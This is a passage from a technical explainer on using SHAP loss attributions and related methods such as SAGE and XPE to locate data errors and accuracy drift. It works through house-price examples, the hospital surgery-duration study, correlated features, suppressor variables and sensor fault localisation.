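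Loss attributions do add information about a single row, because their sign can differ between features. Suppose the clerk enters 2 rooms for the house of 150 square metres and 5 rooms that sold for 450. The SHAP values are 100 for area and −20 for rooms, so an analyst who checks the feature with the largest value would check the area. The loss attributions are −17,600 for area and +2,575 for rooms, and the positive value correctly points to the rooms. They reveal the mistake here because it lowers the estimate, moving it away from an above-average price. The mistake in row (a) was hidden because it raised the estimate towards an above-average price.

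Correct values can look harmful for the same reason. If a house of 150 square metres really has 2 rooms and sells for 420, the model predicts its price exactly, but the loss attribution of rooms is still −20 × (−80) − 225 = +1,375. Any feature that lowers the estimate for an expensive house tends to get a positive share, whether or not its value is correct.

### Why averages over many rows do better

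These chance effects in individual rows largely cancel out when an analyst averages the loss attributions over many rows. To see why from the same formula, suppose the background data are correct and the model's predictions differ from the prices only because of random noise in the prices.

If the records are also correct, the residual is only noise, and d equals noise minus the sum of all the features' contributions. Because the features are independent, the product uᵢ(d + r) averages −sᵢ². Subtracting the other sᵢ² gives a mean loss attribution of −2sᵢ².

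Now suppose a fault scrambles one feature, so that each house is recorded with some other house's floor area. The recorded area is then unrelated to the price, so its product with d averages zero. But the residual now includes the recorded area's contribution, so the product with r averages +sᵢ². Subtracting sᵢ² leaves zero, so scrambling the feature raises its mean loss attribution from −2sᵢ² to 0.

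The mean squared error rises by the same amount, because each residual now contains the difference between the recorded contribution and the true one, which are independent and each have a variance of sᵢ². The other features' means do not change, because their products with the new terms in the residual average zero. The whole rise in error is therefore attributed to the feature that caused it.

An earlier result on random forests provides a check on the factor of two. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases a model's error. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) reports that, in an additive regression model, this importance equals twice the variance of the feature's contribution.

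The same algebra covers other faults. For the house model, the averages are:

| What has happened | Mean for area | Mean for rooms | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7,200 | −450 | 0 |
| Areas scrambled | 0 | −450 | 7,200 |
| Room counts scrambled | −7,200 | 0 | 450 |
| Every area 50 too low | 2,800 | −450 | 10,000 |
| Sale prices scrambled | 0 | 0 | 7,650 |
| Every sale price 100 too high | −7,200 | −450 | 10,000 |
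| Buyers stop paying for area | 0 | −450 | 3,600 |

Scrambled prices raise both means, which would be a useful hint that the fault is in the target. But a constant error in the prices doesn't raise either mean, because it goes into the base value, which is the expected error when no feature values are known.

The last row of the table shows a case with no data error. If buyers stop caring about floor area, that feature's mean loss attribution rises to zero, just as it does when a fault scrambles the areas. Overall error rises less than it does with the fault, but to tell the two cases apart this way, an analyst would have to know how large a rise to expect.

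An error in area can also look the same as an error in price. If every recorded area is 50 square metres too low, the average recorded area falls to 50. The records would be identical if the houses on sale really had become 50 square metres smaller and every price were 100 too high. The loss attribution would assign the error to area in both cases, although in the second case every area is correct.

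Detecting a fault requires averaging over enough rows, and whether loss attributions need fewer rows than overall error depends on the feature. Suppose prices scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 50, and that this noise and both features' contributions follow bell curves. The standard deviation for a single house is then about 3,500 for the squared error and about 1,800 for the loss attribution of rooms. Scrambling the room counts raises both averages by 450, so the attribution needs only about a quarter as many rows to show the fault equally clearly. For area, the attribution has a standard deviation of about 7,900, while scrambling raises both averages by 7,200. Overall error therefore needs fewer rows to detect the area fault, although it would not show which feature to check. Loss attributions are most useful for detecting faults in minor features, whose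 effects are hard to see in a model's overall error.

### The hospital study

The best-known use of loss attributions is the hospital study by Lundberg and colleagues, who trained boosted trees to predict how long surgical procedures would take. The data covered 147,000 procedures between June 2012 and May 2016, each with 2,185 features known before surgery, such as diagnosis codes, procedure type, location and words from free-text notes. According to the study's preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the records came from two large hospitals, and duration was measured as the time the patient spent in the room.

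The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if a hospital were using it. They then computed each procedure's loss attributions and plotted them over time, one feature per plot. For comparison, they plotted the model's overall squared error, which many companies monitor, and smoothed it by averaging over the nearest 1,000 procedures.

The planted swap of operating rooms 6 and 13 came two-thirds of the way through the data. It was not visible in the overall error, because those two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. In the plot for the room 6 feature, the values moved from mostly negative to mostly positive at the swap. Knowing that a procedure took place in room 6 had improved the predictions before the swap, but made them worse afterward.

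Simpler checks could easily miss this fault. According to the preprint, swapping the two rooms' names would not change the feature statistics if the rooms were equally busy. A range check would not help either, since both labels are valid.

A second plot revealed a fault that the researchers had not planted. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the loss attribution of general anaesthesia spiked. The spike came from a group of procedures at one hospital whose records did not list the type of anaesthesia. The system normally filled in that field when staff completed a note about putting the patient to sleep, but a configuration problem had temporarily broken the link, and data cleaning had not caught it. This is stronger evidence than the planted swap because nobody knew about the fault beforehand, and the researchers traced it to its source. A monthly count of blank fields might also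 have found the fault, but it would not have shown that the blanks were hurting predictions.

The third plot showed the drift in the atrial fibrillation feature, which marks a procedure that treats the disorder by destroying small areas of heart tissue. The feature reduced the error during training and early deployment, but was increasing the error by the end. After seeing the plot, the researchers asked the hospital and learned that the procedure had become much quicker. Doctors had begun to use a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, other catheters now measured how firmly they touched the heart wall, and specialised technologists had shortened the preparation.

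To test whether this trend was due to chance, the researchers compared the procedures in the first 30,000 cases of the deployment period with those in the last 60,000 and got a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. They ran the test after seeing the plot, but the p-value is still near 10⁻¹⁵ when multiplied by 2,185 to allow for every plot they might have picked. The trend was real, but the records were accurate. As in the table row where buyers stop paying for area, the plot showed that a feature had stopped helping but not why.

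The study doesn't measure how well this approach would work as a routine search for errors. It includes one planted error, and the researchers knew which plot to look at and when the change would come. An analyst without that knowledge would face 2,185 plots. If 1% of them changed noticeably for harmless reasons, there would be about 22 false leads. The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate or how many other faults the plots failed to reveal. It also uses averages over many procedures, so it is not evidence that a loss attribution can find the wrong value in one badly predicted row.

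### What the software requires

Repeating this with standard tools requires the true labels as well as the features. SHAP's official example, *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, uses a classifier. For the first ten rows, the attributions and the base value add up to the model's actual losses to within one millionth. The base value is no longer a single number, as it is when explaining predictions, because the expected loss before any features are known depends on the label. In the house model, it would be 13,825 for a house that sold for 440 and 3,825 for one that sold for 340.

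According to the documentation of SHAP's tree explainer, the loss option works only with "interventional" perturbation. This is marginal SHAP, which can distort the results when features are correlated. It requires background data, and the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows. Analysts can make monitoring plots like those in the hospital study with a SHAP function that is still labeled preliminary. The function plots one feature at a time, so they must choose which features to look at.

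The package by Jiang and colleagues uses the number of training rows that went down each branch of a tree instead of background data, and computes the shares exactly instead of sampling. It also averages the predictions before squaring the error, so variation among the stand-in values no longer counts. In the house model, this removes the term sᵢ² and leaves φᵢ = uᵢ(d + r). A scrambled feature's mean then rises from −sᵢ² to +sᵢ² instead of from −2sᵢ² to 0. The rise is the same size, but zero has a different meaning. It is therefore better to compare a feature with its own earlier values than to treat zero as the line between good and bad data.

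### Tracing a change in accuracy to particular features

If only the average matters, it can be estimated without explaining every row first. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, a method that does this. A feature's SAGE value equals the mean of its loss attributions across the rows, with the sign reversed so that a useful feature gets a positive score. In the paper's tests, explaining the rows one by one took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many model runs as SAGE.

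They also planted errors in data on a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. In one test set they raised every month by one, and in two others they converted call lengths from minutes to seconds or hours. Each change reduced the model's accuracy. Comparing SAGE values with those from clean validation data revealed the altered feature, and the value for month fell sharply. These results agree with the averaging argument, even though the classifier used real data whose features are unlikely to be independent. But each error affected a whole column, which is the easiest kind for an average to detect. A later method, *iSAGE* (2023), updates the values incrementally as new data arrive.

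Hué and colleagues extend the idea to almost any measure of performance, including mean squared error and R², the share of variation that a model explains. They start from the performance the model would have if the target were unrelated to all the features. For mean squared error in the house model, their method gives the averages in the table above with the sign reversed. In a model that predicts defaults on car loans, they found that the features contributing most to its accuracy were not always those contributing most to individual predictions.

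All these methods need the true targets, which often arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Several groups have therefore tried to explain a loss of accuracy without the targets. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes training a second model to predict how uncertain the first one is, and then computing SHAP values for the second. The features that contribute most to the predicted uncertainty are treated as possible causes of the lost accuracy. This works only if the first model becomes less certain as it becomes less accurate, which may not happen because a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

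*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) instead takes targets from older data. Its method, XPE, pairs each new row with an older row whose target is known, and assumes that the new row has the same target. It chooses the pairs using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. XPE then computes the loss with some features at their new values and the rest at their old ones, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in loss among the features.

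XPE was tested on four sets of images with eight kinds of added damage, such as fog, spatter and changes in brightness. Restoring groups of pixels from the undamaged originals showed how much the loss really changed, which is close to measuring an error effect for each group. The correlation between XPE's scores and the true changes ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, depending on the images and the damage. Two alternatives based on ordinary SHAP values of the prediction had correlations between −0.04 and 0.32, mostly close to zero. One compared the SHAP values before and after the damage, and the other kept only the SHAP values of pixels whose distribution had changed.

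This is the most direct evidence that explaining the error can work better than explaining the prediction, but explaining the error doesn't guarantee a useful repair. In a further test, the researchers removed the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked highest in each image and retrained the model. After this, 20% of the damage to performance remained on fashion images, but 96% remained on chest X-rays. Pixels also differ from the columns of a table, where one wrong entry may matter more than all the others.

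XPE assumes that whatever changed the features did not change the targets. Decker and colleagues proved that if this is nearly true, the estimated loss is nearly right. Dirt on a camera lens satisfies the assumption because it does not alter the object in the picture, but a real change in the population may change the targets too.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when analysts assume the wrong cause. Their example is a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because the code that combines two database tables fails to match some users and fills in zeros, while the users behave as before. The researchers simulated both and estimated the model's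 F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cancellations and false alarms. The table gives the average error of the estimates over 30 draws:

| What really happened | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A faulty match set activity to zero in half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
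| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

XPE makes the third assumption, and the researchers used optimal transport for it too. Each assumption works well when it is true, but a false one gives a worse estimate than assuming that nothing has changed. When both causes are present, neither assumption helps.

One response is to divide the loss of accuracy among causes instead of features. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide it among parts of the process that produced the data, such as the scanner settings or the rules experts used to label the images. Analysts can then estimate how much accuracy would change if only the labelling rules had changed. This addresses the cause of the errors more directly, but it requires a causal model of how the data were produced. Decker and colleagues object that in practice nobody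 has complete causal knowledge.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions instead of errors. It attributes changes in a model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the data. In Californian housing data, the average predicted value was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of the difference came from two changes: more areas had houses with over six rooms, and fewer of those areas had more than one bedroom per house. This can help a business understand its forecasts, but the average prediction can shift by $60,400 without the model becoming any less accurate.

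Leest and colleagues instead use information about the pipeline, such as a marker for each failed match between tables or the age of each stored value. They reproduce the observed fault on older data with known targets, adjust for changes in the population, and measure how much accuracy a repair would recover. This recovered accuracy is the counterpart of the error effect for a whole batch of data. In experiments with simulated faults, treating faults and population changes separately generally improved estimates of current accuracy and of the gain from each repair. The method needs markers that engineers have built in beforehand, so it can rank the faults they have detected but cannot discover one that left no trace in the pipeline.

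## What happens when features are correlated?

So far, a house's area and number of rooms have been independent. In real housing data, larger houses tend to have more rooms, and this correlation complicates both the attributions and the search for bad records.

SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. Marginal SHAP (called interventional in some papers) takes these values from any background row, while conditional SHAP (observational) uses only values that fit the known features. When features are correlated, this difference can produce very different results for the same row.

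### Impossible houses and unused features

Suppose half the houses on the market have 50 square metres and 2 rooms, and the other half have 150 square metres and 6 rooms. The averages are still 100 square metres and 4 rooms. The house model predicts 220 for a small house and 460 for a large one.

To explain a large house, marginal SHAP also uses predictions for a house of 150 square metres with 2 rooms and one of 50 square metres with 6 rooms, although neither exists. The house model gives sensible prices for them, 420 and 260, because it is linear. A neural network trained on the same data could return almost anything. Imagine a second model that matches the house model everywhere except that it returns 900 for 50 square metres with 6 rooms. The SHAP values for the large house are then:

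| | Area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, house model | 100 | 20 |
| Marginal SHAP, second model | −60 | 180 |
| Conditional SHAP, either model | 60 | 60 |

The two models give the same predictions for every house that exists, but marginal SHAP ranks area first for one and rooms first for the other. More generally, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) explains that marginal values can depend heavily on how a model behaves on inputs outside its training data. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) gives an example of such an input: a person under 16 with a driver's licence.

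Conditional SHAP avoids the impossible houses. Area and number of rooms each determine the other, so whichever feature is added first raises the estimate from 340 to 460, and the second adds nothing. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature gets 60, half of the increase.

The drawback of conditional SHAP is that it can credit a feature the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns its first input, x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second input, x₂, always equals x₁, but the model doesn't use it. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional SHAP gives each input ¼, while marginal SHAP gives x₁ the full ½ and x₂ nothing.

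This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on American health survey data to predict whether people would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body-mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body-mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with the features the model used.

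Rozenfeld gives a formula for the simplest case, a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂ whose two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The rest is credit shifted between the features because they are correlated. If the model does not use x₁, then β₁ is zero and φ₁ is ρβ₂x₁/2, which still depends on the recorded value of x₁.

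This can seriously mislead an analyst looking for bad values. Suppose the housing file also lists the number of radiators, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. The house model doesn't use this number, but its correlation with floor area is 0.9. For a house of 150 square metres with 11 radiators, conditional SHAP gives about 60 to area and 40 to radiators. If a clerk types 21 instead of 11, the attributions become about −76 for area and 176 for radiators. Radiators now have by far the largest attribution, and the recorded number is wrong, but the error effect is zero because the prediction hasn't changed.

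### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional SHAP is right. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP because a model's inputs cause its output, so an input's influence should be measured by changing it and leaving the others alone. Rozenfeld agrees, and shows that with two features, conditional SHAP is the average of two causal explanations, one assuming that the first feature causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. In his view, this treats correlation as causation. He considers the impossible feature combinations that marginal SHAP can create a practical problem that better data or better models can reduce.

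Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional SHAP. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but its overall marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. The model could still infer sex from other features, so an auditor who relied on that value would miss the remaining bias. Conditional SHAP gave similar results for both models.

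Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. If a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. When they replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest SHAP value, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with marginal SHAP. But this test favours marginal SHAP by design, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model lowers the prediction by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value.

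A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Conditional SHAP found more of those 40 than marginal SHAP.

Searching for a data error is more like the loan case. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the values someone feeds into the model, and a data error is a difference between the two. Correcting a mistyped room count changes one input and leaves the area as it was, which is the kind of change that marginal SHAP describes. If a model ignores a person's sex, recording it wrongly does not change the prediction. Marginal SHAP is therefore right to give sex a value of zero when someone is looking for the cause of a residual,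 even though that zero would mislead an auditor.

An example in Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, shows the same difference in purpose. Two features record the same quantity in different units, so x₁ is always 2x₂, and the models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ both equal 21x₂. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with means of zero, marginal SHAP gives 20 and 1 for the first model, and 2 and 19 for the second. Zhao and colleagues call this a defect because both features carry the same information. But the difference between the models matters when the data are wrong. If someone records x₁ as 3 instead of 2, the prediction is off by 10 in the first model and by 1 in the second.

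Row (a) shows what each version does with a mistake. The house has 150 square metres and 4 rooms, but the clerk entered 7. Suppose area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8, with the standard deviations used earlier, 30 square metres and 1.5 rooms:

| | Area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, 7 rooms recorded | 100 | 30 |
| Marginal SHAP, correct record | 100 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, 7 rooms recorded | 62 | 68 |
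| Conditional SHAP, correct record | 110 | −10 |

In a linear model, correlation doesn't affect marginal SHAP values, so the mistake changes only the SHAP value of rooms, by 30. With conditional SHAP, the mistake raises the SHAP value of rooms by 78 and lowers area's by 48, although the area is correct.

Conditional SHAP ranks the feature with the error first here, but not because the recorded values are inconsistent. With this correlation, a typical house of 150 square metres has 6 rooms, so the false record of 7 is closer to normal than the true 4. A house of the same size that really had 7 rooms would get the same SHAP values.

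### LIME's altered copies and the lasso

LIME has a similar problem with impossible rows. Its standard version for tabular data makes altered copies of a row by changing each feature independently, so some copies have combinations that never occur. If LIME used the four combinations of 50 or 150 square metres with 2 or 6 rooms, all weighted equally, it would recover the house model's slopes of 2 per square metre and 10 per room. For the model that returns 900 for the impossible small house, it would give slopes of −1.2 and 90. Using a narrower neighbourhood helps only if the model's predictions are reasonable throughout it.

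Copies that preserved the correlations would avoid this, but they would make it harder to choose features. LIME uses the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. If two features are identical, only the sum of their coefficients affects the fit. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all fit equally well and have the same penalty. When the features are nearly identical, which one the lasso keeps depends on small random differences in the sample.

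The same thing happens when analysts use the lasso to train the model itself. Chen and colleagues found that a related method, the elastic net, avoids this by spreading the weight across correlated genes. It adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which is smaller for coefficients of 1 and 1 (1² + 1² = 2) than for 2 and 0 (2² + 0² = 4).

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no method of ranking features can fully avoid such arbitrary choices. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and complete if it orders every pair of features. When two features are interchangeable, retraining can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A complete ranking that reflects each model must then change after retraining, so it can't be both faithful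 and stable. The researchers checked the proof by computer and also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The result still applies to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal causal effects.

One solution is to average the SHAP values of 25 or more models and report ties between interchangeable features. This helps show which features matter in general, but it is less useful for explaining one bad prediction, which came from a particular model. If that model relies on area rather than rooms, even arbitrarily, a wrong area will distort its prediction more than a wrong room count. An average over 25 other models would hide that reliance.

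### How blame leaks to a clean feature

For independent features, scrambling one raised only its own mean loss attribution, by the same amount that the mean squared error rose. This is no longer true when features are correlated. The following derivation is new, but it uses only the algebra of the independent case.

The model is again additive, the background data are correct, and the loss attributions are marginal. As before, uᵢ is feature i's SHAP value for the prediction, d is the average prediction minus the target, r is the residual, and sᵢ² is the variance of feature i's contribution. The new quantity is cᵢⱼ, the covariance between the contributions of features i and j.

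When the features in S are known, the expected squared error is still (d + sum of uⱼ over S)² plus the variance of everything unknown. But the variance of a sum of correlated quantities includes 2cᵢₖ for each pair. Bringing in feature i therefore removes sᵢ² and also 2cᵢₖ for every feature k that is still unknown. Each other feature is unknown in half of all orders, which leaves

φᵢ = uᵢ(d + r) − sᵢ² − (sum of cᵢₖ over the other features)

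When the records are correct, uᵢd averages −sᵢ² minus the same sum, and r is only noise. The mean loss attribution is then −2sᵢ² minus twice that sum.

Scrambling feature i makes its recorded values unrelated to everything else. Its product with d then averages zero, and its product with r averages sᵢ². The mean loss attribution becomes minus the sum of the covariances, so it rises by 2sᵢ² plus that sum.

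For a clean feature j, the product with d doesn't change, but the residual now contains the recorded contribution of feature i minus the true one. The recorded contribution is unrelated to feature j, and the true one has covariance cᵢⱼ with it, so the mean loss attribution of feature j changes by −cᵢⱼ.

Suppose there are only two features, with sᵢ² = 4 and sⱼ² = 16. Scrambling feature i raises the mean squared error by 8 in every case, but the covariance determines who gets the blame:

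| Covariance | Change for the scrambled feature | Change for the clean feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | 0 |
| 7 | +15 | −7 |
| −7 | +1 | +7 |

With a covariance of −7, the clean feature is assigned 7 of the 8 units of blame. An analyst who checked the feature whose attribution rose most would examine a column with no errors.

Negative covariances between contributions are easy to find. Larger houses, for example, are often further from the city centre. Area raises the price and distance lowers it, so their contributions tend to offset each other even though the two features are positively correlated.

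The leak is worst when the fault is in a minor feature that offsets a major one, because the covariance grows with the size of both contributions, while the true blame, 2sᵢ², depends only on the scrambled feature. If the clean feature's contribution had a variance of 100 instead of 16, the covariance could be −15, and the scrambled feature's mean loss attribution would fall by 7, as if the fault had made it more useful. Loss attributions had seemed most valuable for faults in minor features. The leak also affects SAGE values that use marginal stand-ins, because these values are the same averages with the sign reversed.

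Adding more rows doesn't remove the leak, because the leak is part of the average itself. When the covariance is positive, the scrambled feature at least stands out even more than it should.

### Sensors that share a signal

*On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies the same problem in sensors, testing whether Shapley values can show which sensor is sending corrupted readings. It applies Shapley values to an anomaly score rather than a regression prediction. For any set of sensors, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability density of their readings under normal conditions, so unusual readings get high scores. The paper's test flags a sensor if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. A simpler test uses only one term of the Shapley calculation, the score of that sensor's reading alone.

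The researchers proved that the tests are identical when the sensors are independent. In that case, the joint density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the amount a sensor adds to the score doesn't depend on which sensors come before it.

The tests can differ sharply when two sensors are correlated. The researchers set the correlation to 0.8, left sensor 1 alone, and added a constant between 1 and 20 to sensor 2's readings. As the constant grew, the probability that the Shapley test would wrongly flag sensor 1 approached one. The probability that the one-term test would do so stayed the same, because sensor 1's readings had not changed.

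In half of the feature orders, sensor 2 comes first. If it reads 20 too high, sensor 1 is expected to read high too, so a normal reading from sensor 1 looks very unlikely. Sensor 1 is therefore blamed even though it is working correctly.

Sensor 2, the faulty one, still gets more blame than sensor 1. With two sensors, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their individual scores, because the joint score cancels. If sensor 1 reads exactly its average, sensor 2 reads 20 too high and both have a standard deviation of 2, the Shapley values are about 44 and 94, apart from small constants. An analyst who checked the sensor with the larger value would find the fault. The failure comes from comparing each sensor's value with a fixed threshold, as an automatic alarm would probably do.

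A follow-up by Fang and Blum (2026), *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, replaced the score with the best possible classifier for each set of sensors. This time only sensor 1 could be corrupted. The two tests were again identical for independent sensors. For strongly correlated sensors, the paper reports that the Shapley test is better when the correlation is positive and worse when it is negative. With an added constant of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the Shapley test's reported error rate is 3% at a correlation of 0.8 and 31% at −0.8, compared with 23% for the one-term test.

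The difference between positive and negative correlation must be a mistake. Reversing the sign of every reading from sensor 2 turns a correlation of −0.8 into 0.8 without losing any information, and the paper's formulas give the same Shapley value for sensor 1 either way. The proof treats a coefficient as positive, but that coefficient has the same sign as the correlation. The error rate calculated from the paper's formula for the Shapley value is about 12% for both signs. The reported 3% is also too low, because even the best possible test using both readings is wrong about 11% of the time.

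With that correction, the studies are consistent. If sensor 2 is known to be healthy, its readings indicate what sensor 1 should read, and using the correlation nearly halves the error rate. But if sensor 2 is the faulty one, the same correlation makes sensor 1 look faulty. An analyst looking for a fault usually doesn't know which case applies.

Engineers who monitor industrial processes call this effect smearing. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022) studies it using 18 sensors on a light aircraft. Principal component analysis (PCA) models how the sensors normally vary together, and the squared prediction error measures how far a new set of readings departs from that pattern. A traditional contribution plot divides this error among the sensors, and engineers suspect the sensor with the largest share.

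A three-sensor example shows how this can fail. Suppose all three sensors have a standard deviation of 1, sensors 2 and 3 are unrelated, and sensor 1 normally reads 0.71 times their sum. If sensor 2 reads 10 too high and everything else is at its average, the plot shows a contribution of 12.5 for sensor 1, which is healthy, and only 6.25 each for sensors 2 and 3.

Reconstruction-based contributions instead measure how much the squared error would fall if one sensor's reading were replaced by its best correction. In the example, all three sensors score 25 because correcting any one of them would restore the pattern. Row (b) has the same ambiguity, since several corrections removed the residual. With more relations among the sensors, a wrong correction usually leaves some relations violated. Cartocci and colleagues cite a proof of a guarantee that contribution plots lack: if a single fault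 accounts for the whole deviation, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one. This holds approximately when the fault is large compared with normal variation.

To reduce false alarms further, Cartocci and colleagues keep a running score for each sensor. At each reading, ten times a second, the top-ranked sensor gains 0.01 points and every other sensor loses 0.005. The system declares a sensor faulty only when its score reaches 0.2, which takes at least two seconds. This helps when the wrong sensor ranks first only occasionally, but it cannot fix a consistent bias towards the wrong sensor.

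### Features that clean up other features

A feature that is unrelated to the target can still improve a prediction if it is correlated with another feature. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. In the simplest example from *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), the target Y and a feature X₂ are independent, and another feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels X₂ and leaves Y. X₂ has the same weight as X₁, although X₂ alone does not help predict Y.

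*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) contrasts suppressors with confounded features, which are associated with the target because something else influences both. Using a suppressor often improves a model, whereas relying on a confounded feature can ruin it when that feature's association with the target changes.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

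glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. Eating a large breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes. But if glucose is high, a large breakfast offers another explanation for it, so diabetes becomes less likely. Shapley values therefore show high carbohydrate intake as evidence against diabetes. A reader could easily conclude that a big breakfast protects people from it.

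Many attribution methods give credit to suppressors. In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all failed to identify suppressors as unimportant. Haufe and colleagues add that a model with few features can have the same problem, since any feature it keeps may be a suppressor. They consider giving credit to suppressors a basic flaw because users take a high score to mean that a feature is associated with the target.

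When the goal is to find data errors, however, attribution methods should give credit to suppressors. Suppose someone records the breakfast of a patient with diabetes as 160 grams of carbohydrates instead of 60. A model that adjusts for breakfast will subtract 40 too much from the glucose reading. Diabetes adds exactly 40, so the patient will look healthy. In the model X₁ + X₂, any error in X₂ changes the prediction by the same amount. If an attribution method gave suppressors no credit, the analyst could overlook a column whose errors cause wrong predictions.

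Suppressors make mean loss attributions less reliable because their contributions offset those of the features whose noise they cancel. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the covariance between the two contributions is minus the variance of X₂. By the leakage formula, scrambling X₂ raises the mean loss attributions of X₁ and X₂ by the same amount, so half of the increase is assigned to X₁, which was not scrambled.

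### A simulation with 50 features

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports a simulation of how much this matters at ordinary levels of correlation. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few much stronger correlations, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets, the target was a linear combination of the features plus noise.

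They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the top ten features with the true ranking, based on the coefficients they had used to generate the data. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

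Agreement was close to 1 when features were independent, but when they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. Features that were truly among the top three drivers often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true importance moved up.

Whether this test is fair depends on how the ranking will be used. SHAP and LIME explain the fitted model, but their scores in the simulation measure how well they match the process that generated the data. If a random forest relies on a correlated feature instead of the true driver, a method that ranks that feature first describes the forest correctly but still loses points. The scores therefore combine the model's errors in learning the true coefficients with the method's errors in describing the model.

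The linear regression could help to separate them. With 50,000 rows, it should estimate 50 coefficients accurately unless the noise or some of the correlations are very strong. Marginal SHAP values for a linear model are proportional to its coefficients, so if the features have similar spreads, the SHAP ranking should be close to the truth even when the features are correlated. A low score for the regression would need another explanation, such as true coefficients so close together that small estimation errors change their order. Comparing each ranking with the regression's fitted coefficients would show how much of the disagreement comes from SHAP or LIME.

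The effect of a data error also depends on the fitted model. If the model ignores a feature that truly drives the outcome, a wrong value in that feature does not change the prediction error. The simulation contains no data errors, so it cannot show how often the top-ranked feature would be the one with the bad value. It is still a good warning against reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives the outcome in the real world, as many people do.

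### Conditional SHAP, causal SHAP and grouping

Frye and colleagues provide the best evidence that conditional SHAP can help find bad values. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In 1% of the rows, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, as if five sensors had gone wrong together. An outlier detector found these rows with perfect accuracy, and they checked whether the five largest SHAP values belonged to the five wrong features.

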